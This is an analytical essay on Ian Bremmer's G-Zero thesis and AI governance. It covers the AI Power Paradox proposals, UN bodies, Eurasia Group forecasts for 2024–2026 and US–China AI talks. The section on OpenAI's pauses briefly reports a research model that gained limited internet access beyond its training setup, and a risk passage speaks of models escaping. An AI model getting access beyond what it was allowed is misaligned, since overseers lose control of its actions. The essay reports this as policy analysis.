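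Bremmer had already conceded in 2021 that governments have the means to rein in corporations, which are created by law and keep their servers, staff and money on territory that states control. But he doubted whether governments were "able and willing" to do so, the same two-part test that defines G-Zero. Governments differ greatly in their ability. Washington can put pressure on SpaceX through laws, licences and contracts, while Ukraine could only make requests. The technopolar argument is therefore much stronger for weak and middling states than for the two countries where most of the companies are based.

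Even in the United States, the balance of power between the government and AI companies is unsettled. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were relying on its model, Claude, in operations in Iran. Segal also reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

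### Can companies fill the vacuum?

G-Zero began as a claim about countries, but GZERO Media's *State of the World with Ian Bremmer* lists technology companies among the new players "stepping into this power vacuum". On this view, companies write the rules of the digital world.

That does not end the G-Zero, because companies are not countries. For a few months Starlink looked like leadership in Bremmer's sense, because SpaceX provided the service free to Ukraine when it was under attack. But Ukraine got only as much as SpaceX's owner chose to give, and had nobody to appeal to when he refused. Companies can take over a state's power without its obligations. War on the Rocks' *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* similarly complains that large technology firms "cherry-pick the privileges of state-like power".

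The lack of global leadership and the power of technology companies also reinforce each other. Bremmer wrote in 2025 that a "vacuum of global leadership" was stifling the few remaining efforts to govern technology internationally, so companies faced fewer checks. Powerful companies in turn make agreement harder, since a deal on AI needs both their cooperation and that of governments.

### The AI power paradox

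Bremmer builds on this view in his fullest proposal for AI, *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), written with Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI developer Inflection AI. They argue that AI creates problems for governments and makes those problems progressively harder to solve.

AI is hard to govern partly because it advances so quickly. The computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, so rules soon fell behind. The technology also spreads easily. Within three years of OpenAI's GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth its size, and Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its release. Nearly all AI has both civilian and military uses, which makes dangerous systems hard to separate from useful ones. Every government and company that can afford to compete wants the advantage, and Washington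 and Beijing both see the contest as zero-sum. Outside China, private companies control the models and are the only ones who understand most of what the models do. As governments wait, the systems become more capable and reach more people, and governments grow more dependent on the firms that make them.

Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) gives a simpler version, in which AI is too powerful to govern easily and too beneficial to ban. This is an ordinary dilemma that also applies to cars. The essay's version is more worrying because it implies that delay does harm.

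Bremmer and Suleyman reject nuclear arms control as the model for AI. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are difficult and expensive to build and belong to governments, AI systems are easy to copy and steal and belong to companies. Governments can restrict the advanced chips needed to train a powerful model, but a trained model needs far fewer chips to run, so these restrictions do little to stop it from spreading.

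Bremmer and Suleyman model their proposal on financial regulation. Ordinary bank supervisors check whether each bank is sound. "Macroprudential" regulators look for dangers to the financial system as a whole, such as many banks making the same bet, which can bring down the system even when each bank looks healthy. The Financial Stability Board, the Bank for International Settlements and the IMF do this work internationally. "Technoprudentialism" would do the same for technology, identifying and reducing AI's threats to global stability without stifling innovation. It also borrows the idea that some companies are so important to the system that they need special attention.

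### Five principles and three institutions

The authors want five principles to guide any such system. Eurasia Group's *5 Principles for AI Governance* (2023) defines each briefly, and the essay explains them in more detail.

- Precautionary: prevent harms before they happen, because some may be irreversible. Developers and owners should have to show that a system is reasonably safe.
- Agile: change the rules as quickly as the technology changes.
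- Inclusive: bring in everyone needed to make regulation work, above all the technology companies, but also researchers and civil society.
- Impermeable: leave no gaps, either between countries or along the supply chain from chips to users.
- Targeted: match the tool to the risk, since disinformation and an uncontrollable AI need different remedies.

They then propose at least three institutions. The table combines the essay with Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023).

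| Institution | Task | Members | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence | Establish the facts: assess AI and its risks, forecast, and set out policy options | A scientific body convened by the United Nations | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Arms control-style regime | Prevent an all-out race and the spread of dangerous systems, by monitoring chips and data centres | The United States, China and their largest technology companies | Cold War arms control |
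| Geotechnology Stability Board | Manage disruption: find weak points, respond to crises and get dangerous open-source models taken down | Technical experts backed by national regulators and standards bodies, working closely with companies | The Financial Stability Board |

The authors rejected arms control earlier, but here they give it a smaller role. Chips and data centres are the part of AI most like uranium because they are scarce, expensive and physical, so inspectors can count them. Such controls could slow the development of new frontier models, but the stability board would have to deal with those already in circulation.

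The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that the search for a single global AI body had faded within a year and that many people now expected overlapping institutions. Bremmer and Suleyman agreed with wider opinion on that point at least.

### Who would build them?

If nobody can lead, it is unclear who would create these bodies or make anyone obey them. Bremmer and Suleyman admit that the political will is missing and that "all incentives point toward continued inaction". They rely on self-interest to change this, since the United States and China both have reason to keep powerful AI systems away from criminals and others who could threaten a state's authority, and a well-designed governance system could suit everyone. The Cold War offers some support for this, because it suggests that rivals may agree to keep a weapon from third parties long before they agree to limit themselves. While still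 competing in an arms race, Washington and Moscow worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aimed to keep nuclear weapons from other countries.

Eurasia Group argued that technoprudential bodies would sit "above" geopolitics, just as financial regulation operates largely above normal politics because everyone recognises financial stability as a vital public good. The history of finance suggests otherwise. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board during the emergency of 2009, a period of cooperation that Drezner credits largely to American power. The board cannot legally bind its members and depends on national regulators to carry out what they agree. Bremmer and Suleyman want their version to have "clear authority" to remove a dangerous AI model or direct national authorities to do so, a power the Financial Stability Board has never had.

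Impermeability is even harder to achieve. The authors argue that AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, unlike climate policy, which depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. If each of 190 countries independently had a 1 percent chance of letting a disastrous model escape in a given year, the chance of at least one escape that year would be about 85 percent. With ten developers instead of 190 countries, it would be just under 10 percent. If the authors are right, an agreement that every country joined would still fail if compliance were merely good.

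Their remedy is to make joining easy and leaving hard, but that needs an enforcer, which a G-Zero world lacks. They also say that states should keep a final veto over policy, and each veto would open the kind of gap they want to close. The proposal therefore assumes much of the leadership that Bremmer has long said is missing. A less ambitious version, focused on chips and the few leading developers, would need fewer governments to agree. It would leave gaps, but it might gain some time. The authors expected open-source versions of frontier models to appear two or three years after the originals.

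### A seat at the table

Bremmer and Suleyman want technology companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI. They argue that rules made without the companies would fail because governments neither understand nor control the technology, and that companies that help write the rules are bound by them.

The obvious danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulators to its own interests. The authors warn against it, and they would not give companies the same rights as states and would leave final decisions to governments. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), an article for the IMF's magazine, also says that the businesses controlling AI have little incentive to regulate themselves. The example of finance is less reassuring than the authors suggest. The Financial Stability Board consists of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, not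 the banks they supervise. Before 2008, international rules known as Basel II let large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they needed, and many turned out to have far too little.

The government veto protects the public only if governments are independent of the companies. Bremmer later wrote in *The Technopolar Paradox* that technology moguls in Washington could hire or fire their own regulators and write or erase their own rules. If so, they would partly control the American veto. Governments still need developers' knowledge, but they can get it by requiring access to models, which the 2023 essay also recommends, without making the developers parties to a treaty.

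Both authors had commercial ties to the industry. Inflection AI was one of the seven companies that made voluntary safety pledges in July 2023. The essay disclosed this, and called the pledges welcome but no substitute for binding law. Suleyman moved to Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. Microsoft is also GZERO Media's partner in Global Stage, a series of events and broadcasts that often deals with AI, according to GZERO Media's *Agentic AI*. GZERO Media's *Global Stage AI for Good Summit* shows that the partnership was still running in July 2026. According to GZERO Media's *Global Stage at the Abu Dhabi Global AI Summit* (2025), Eurasia Group presented that summit with Microsoft, the technology company G42 and a foundation for responsible AI. Eurasia Group also advised companies on AI governance in *Comprehensive AI governance needed now*, a joint report with the accounting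 firm PwC.

None of this shows that sponsors shaped Bremmer's views, and his 2025 essay is scathing about Musk. It is gentler on Microsoft, which it presents as a defender of Ukraine and a thriving national champion. Companies like these would benefit from a formal role in rule-making, which is a reason to want better evidence for giving them one than the claim that rules made without them would fail.

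### From the essay to the United Nations

In October 2023, two months after the essay appeared, the UN formed its High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from government, companies, universities and civil society. Bremmer sat on its executive committee and was a rapporteur with Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents a majority consensus, so Bremmer may not agree with everything in it.

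GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* lists its seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel on AI
2. a twice-yearly policy dialogue
3. an exchange for technical standards
4. a network of centres to train people and provide computing power
5. a global fund for countries with few resources
6. a framework for AI training data
7. an AI office in the UN Secretariat

The scientific panel closely resembles the essay's fact-finding body, and both are compared to the climate panel. The arms control regime has no counterpart among the Advisory Body's seven recommendations. The stability board has only a weak counterpart in the policy dialogue, where governments would voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. Companies would contribute to the discussions but would not sign any agreements. The Advisory Body wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the AI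 industry "cannot be justified".

Its report also focuses much more on poorer countries. The body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. Only the seven members of the G7, which Bremmer says no longer reflects the balance of power, had joined all of them. The training network, the fund and the data framework are meant to widen access to AI. The 2023 essay mentioned the lack of access but proposed no institution to address it.

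Bremmer and Schaake defended the result in the Taipei Times (2024) after UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which took up several of the recommendations and approved the scientific panel in principle. They wrote that cooperation was still possible "despite this geopolitical recession" and that AI was a rare global issue on which every country could gain. They saw the UN's first task as bringing countries to a common view of the technology, "not to compel governance". That aim is realistic for a world without a leader, and a panel of experts can begin work without one. However, it leaves out the parts of the 2023 plan that were meant to impose restraints.

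## How the predictions compare with events from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, Eurasia Group forecast an "AI Wild West." The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Both developments count against the forecast, although neither restricts what AI developers can do.

Each Top Risks report covers one calendar year and gives no probabilities for these forecasts. The verdicts below apply to that year unless otherwise noted.

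| Forecast | Made for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' attention to AI will fade | 2024 | Partly borne out |
| Governments and companies will defect from voluntary agreements | 2024 | Partly borne out, mostly a year late |
| AI disinformation will disrupt elections on an unprecedented scale | 2024 | Wrong |
| Advanced AI will spread to new countries and companies | 2024 | Partly borne out |
| Trump will repeal Biden's executive order on AI | 2025 | Borne out |
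| EU-US and G7 coordination on AI will end or shrink | 2025 | Partly borne out |
| AI safety institutes will keep working together | 2025 | Borne out |
| The US and China will reach no meaningful safety agreement | 2025 | Borne out for 2025, too vague to judge for 2026 |
| Only limits on data, computing power, energy or money will constrain AI | 2025 onwards | Partly borne out |

### Attention and defection

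Leaders continued to discuss AI after 2023, but many no longer mentioned its dangers. The series of summits that began at Bletchley shows this change, as well as who was willing to sign the resulting agreements.

| Summit | Countries that signed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27, plus the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
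| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Signed | Signed |

The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that too much regulation could kill the industry, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and committed its signatories to little.

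By September 2026 AI safety again had the attention of heads of government. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' coming meeting. Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, described "a frenzy of headlines about AI safety" two weeks before the meeting. Eurasia Group had thought it would take a major crisis to bring safety back to leaders' attention, but warnings from people inside the industry seem to have been enough. Eurasia Group was right that governments would lose their sense of urgency, but it attributed this to wars and the economy, and the stronger cause was the desire to win at AI.

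Defection came later than forecast. In 2024 governments and companies were still joining agreements. At Seoul sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks before the Paris summit, but several missed the deadline. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published a safety report, and sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. The American refusal to sign in Paris also counts as defection, because Eurasia Group's definition includes declining to join. This broad definition makes the forecast easy to satisfy, since some government will always decline to join an agreement.

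### Elections and proliferation

The election forecast was the least accurate. Eurasia Group expected political chaos "on an unprecedented scale", but GZERO Media's year-end *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* named only Romania, South Korea and Pakistan as countries where AI had distorted politics. These three examples are weaker than they sound.

Romania's case is the most serious. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services described a TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The campaign relied on coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendation algorithm much more than on AI-made content. Eurasia Group had also warned about "algorithm-driven" disinformation, so it deserves some credit. In Pakistan, the party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan used a clone of his voice to give speeches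 he had approved, and told listeners so. South Korea's election commission found 129 deepfakes in less than three weeks before the April vote, but it was looking for them because parliament had just banned them. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections.

Nobody can check Eurasia Group's claim that disinformation was the most likely trigger of a crisis in global democracy, because the claim is about the relative odds of events, most of which did not happen.

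Eurasia Group's forecast of proliferation was better. In July 2024 Meta released a model that was close to the best of the time and that anyone could download, and in January 2025 the little-known Chinese company DeepSeek did the same with a model that could reason through hard problems. But Eurasia Group had also expected new countries to break the dominance of the United States and China, and the most capable models still came from those two. Its warning about "rogue actors" looks stronger now than it did in 2024. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that cyberattackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had an interest in making the claim, since he was arguing for keeping America's technological lead.

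### Washington and its allies

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and two weeks after Bremmer and Kupchan published their forecast. This was easy to predict because he had promised to do it. Federal testing continued in a reduced form. The government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still tested models by agreement with their developers.

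The forecast for the safety institutes was less obvious but also correct. Their international network, founded in November 2024, ran a joint test of AI agents in 2025 with the United States still a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaving out the word "safety". Technical staff seem to have kept cooperating partly by making their work sound less political.

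Bremmer and Kupchan were half right about cooperation with allies. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council last met at ministerial level in April 2024, under Biden, and held no such meeting in 2025. But the G7 kept working on AI. In 2023 it had written a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In June 2025 its leaders, including Trump, issued a joint statement on AI for prosperity, which was mainly about helping businesses adopt the technology. The United States had stepped back more from joint work on AI risks than from joint work on AI in general.

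### Three summits with China

The United States and China reached no meaningful agreement on AI safety in 2025, as Bremmer and Kupchan had expected. In 2026 Trump and Xi met three times before December, and they discussed AI each time.

After the Beijing summit in May, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Asked which guardrails, he said standard ones. Chow reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that the two governments did agree to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would be useful even without a deal, because Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

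American and Chinese teams discussed AI again just before the September summit in Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and the channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the announcements from both capitals, which differ in small ways. The White House called the dialogue a Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump prefers the name "super intelligence", while the Chinese government called it an AI Dialogue. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November and Beijing "in" November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

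Three days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, on 19 November, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The two men still agreed that minimum guardrails for AI were needed. Trump then said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

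The most specific result came a day later, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, in which AI may not launch "major" military actions by itself. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a single target, but the second might not. Being "involved" is also weaker than being in control, since a person who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

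It goes further than the Biden-era understanding on nuclear weapons because it also covers conventional forces. But neither country could easily tell whether the other was complying, since a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose to fire it.

Bremmer and Kupchan did not define "meaningful," so whether all this amounts to a meaningful agreement depends on how the word is read. No agreement limits what either country may build, so the prediction of a meaningful agreement fails if the word requires such a limit. The incident channel might qualify if the word includes steps that could prevent an accidental war, because a country whose AI system damages a rival's power grid by mistake needs a quick way to explain that it was not an attack.

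### Bremmer's view of the diplomacy

Bremmer was pessimistic about AI diplomacy throughout 2026. At the Munich Security Conference in February, he said there was "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI. The GZERO Media clip of his remarks describes a relationship with no coordination or governance framework. In June he wrote that the "accelerating breakdown in relations among major governments" would leave AI with virtually no effective regulation. He saw an arms race among companies as well as between the two countries. In September, two days after the two countries announced the incident channel, a video came out in which he saw them heading for confrontation.

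In November Bremmer interviewed Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (GZERO Media, 2026) presents Buchanan's view that stronger regulation is urgent but the race with China makes it harder to slow down. The full episode, *The high stakes of the global AI race* (GZERO Media, 2026), also covers why democracies find it especially difficult to keep AI under control.

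The remark about zero trust may be true but still a poor guide to what the two governments will do, since it is mostly countries that distrust each other that need a hotline. The talk of a breakdown fits less well with Eurasia Group's own forecast. *The Top Risks of 2026* (2026) classed imminent conflict between the United States and China as a red herring, and the three summits support that judgment. Bremmer could answer that relations in general have calmed while rivalry over AI has not, and the new chip restrictions support him. Even so, distrust over AI did not prevent the two governments from starting to talk about it.

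### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's actions in 2026 tested the last forecast in the table. In August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without any live internet connection.

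OpenAI stopped because it was worried about what its models might do, not because it was short of data, computing power, energy or money. The forecast did not include this reason for stopping. The pauses also fit poorly with the simplest model of the race, in which it is always a mistake for one developer to slow down while the others don't. They fit better with a model in which a developer that rushes ahead expects to suffer from its own accidents.

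Still, the second pause lasted only eleven days. OpenAI chose when to start and stop, and its competitors did not have to pause. This is weak evidence that companies will hold back when doing so is expensive. The ban on internet access is a more lasting constraint, but it limits how OpenAI trains its models, not how capable they become.

The forecast also treats government action and shortages of computing power as separate, but for Chinese developers the two overlap. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy, under licence, was the second-tier H200. The American government imposed this limit on computing power to keep China behind, so it would slow China in the race without making the United States any more careful.

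### How Eurasia Group marked its own work

GZERO Media, which belongs to Eurasia Group, reviews the forecasts every December. The 2024 reviewer discloses that he has contributed to the Top Risks reports for twenty years. In his verdict on "Ungoverned AI", he mentions the three countries, says the technology is in its infancy, and predicts that Elon Musk's influence on Trump will make larger disruptions more likely. He does not assess attention, defection or proliferation.

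A year later, GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* called "AI unbound" the hardest risk to evaluate because much AI development happens out of view. It concluded that the forecast "may have been a bit early", and cited China's success in getting Washington to allow chip exports and the Communist Party's ability to keep AI from disrupting its politics. Neither point has much to do with the forecast. The five predictions from that entry in the table, however, concern public events, and most are quick to check. By the standard used here, Eurasia Group judged itself more harshly than necessary.

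The report ranked a "US-China breakdown" third among its risks for 2025, which the review calls the report's least accurate prediction. In GZERO Media's *Revisiting the top geopolitical risks of 2025* (2025), Bremmer says that relations broke down sharply but much more briefly than expected, because Trump backed off once Beijing retaliated. He judged that the prediction "The G-Zero wins" had played out largely as expected.

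The two clear successes among the AI forecasts were that Trump would keep his promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and that technical staff would continue their work. The bolder forecasts did less well, as is common in forecasting, and the boldest, about elections, failed. This record gives only modest support to the G-Zero theory, partly because someone could have predicted the repeal without it.

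### Would a deal between two powers be enough?

If the United States and China lead in AI, a bargain between them may be enough to govern it. Some scholars saw the beginnings of such a bargain at the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford University's DigiChina, thought the summit's less noticed achievement was to start building institutions to address weaknesses the two countries share. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

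The best evidence for this view comes from trade. The 2025 review attributes the calmer relationship to China's restrictions on critical mineral exports, which convinced Trump that a fight would hurt the United States too. Nobody enforced the truce that followed, and it didn't require trust, because each side could seriously damage the other. Bremmer and Kupchan had expected distrust to drive the two countries apart, and they underestimated how far mutual fear could substitute for a leader.

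The same method probably would not work for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations described the new trade bodies as "a management device" and noted that the Board of Trade deals with goods that are not sensitive, leaving AI and advanced chips "outside the room". The trade truce has also survived through short extensions, including a two-month extension agreed in September. Short extensions are good enough for tariffs because a government can restore them if the other side cheats, but a country that cheats on an AI agreement for two months may have a finished model by the end of that period.

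Both this reading and the G-Zero account accept that no bargain exists now, but they differ on whether one is likely and what it would achieve. If the two-power reading is right, Washington and Beijing should be able to agree on limits that require real concessions, such as inspections of each other's largest data centres, and developers elsewhere should be too far behind to undermine the agreement. If Bremmer is right, the talks should produce only channels and principles. A strict agreement between the two powers, followed by a dangerous model from a third country, would count against both accounts. It would refute the two-power reading and also show that two willing leaders were not enough.

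### Many institutions and no leader

Others hope that a collection of partial institutions can govern AI, much as Keohane thought governments could cooperate without a hegemon. The number of these institutions has grown quickly.

- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect after five ratifications, and governments may leave out national security.
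- The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against.
- The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Most leading American developers signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, though Meta refused.

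Elizabeth Cousens, who heads the United Nations Foundation, said in September 2026 that demand for international coordination was growing (GZERO Media, *Is the world moving toward a global agreement on AI governance?*, 2026). The vote on the panel supports her. An American "no" would once have blocked a new UN body or left it with few members, but this time it had little effect. Bodies that only study and discuss can evidently get started without a leading power.

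Burdensome rules are faring worse. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The requirements would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices. European governments worried about falling behind American and Chinese companies, and the Trump administration had attacked the EU's digital rules as unfair to American firms, though no foreign power can veto European law. The delay does not extend to the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI.

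The G-Zero account allows for the existence of institutions but predicts that they will give way when they become too burdensome for a powerful country or company, so counting them will not settle the argument. A better test is whether the European Commission holds firm if it fines a leading American developer or makes it change a frontier model and Washington threatens to retaliate. If the Commission did so several times, partial institutions would be governing frontier AI without a leader. If it backed down or never tried, Bremmer would have the better explanation.

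### Could G-Zero be shown wrong?

Bremmer makes two claims, and different evidence would count against each. The first is that nobody is both willing and able to lead. This would be false of AI if the United States and China, or some other group, set rules that other countries followed, and kept to those rules themselves even when doing so hurt their own interests. The second is that AI is ungoverned because there is no leader. Effective rules that arose without a leader would refute this claim, as would a strong leader that let its own companies do as they liked.

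Both claims are hard to test. Defenders of the descriptive claim can say that an active country is not truly "willing" because it acts for itself. Defenders of the causal claim can dismiss almost any new agreement as too weak to be "meaningful" or "effective", the words that Bremmer and Kupchan rely on. Neither argument is dishonest, and either may be correct in a given case, but a claim that can always be defended this way predicts nothing. Eurasia Group could avoid the problem by stating in January what would count as evidence for or against its claims. It might predict, with a probability, that by the end of the year no inspector from either power will have entered the other's data centres, or that neither government will have used the incident channel in a real emergency.

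Trump and Xi's fourth meeting, due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, may provide some evidence. A written version of the military understanding that defined a "major" action and included a way to check compliance would be their first agreement on AI that either side could be caught breaking.
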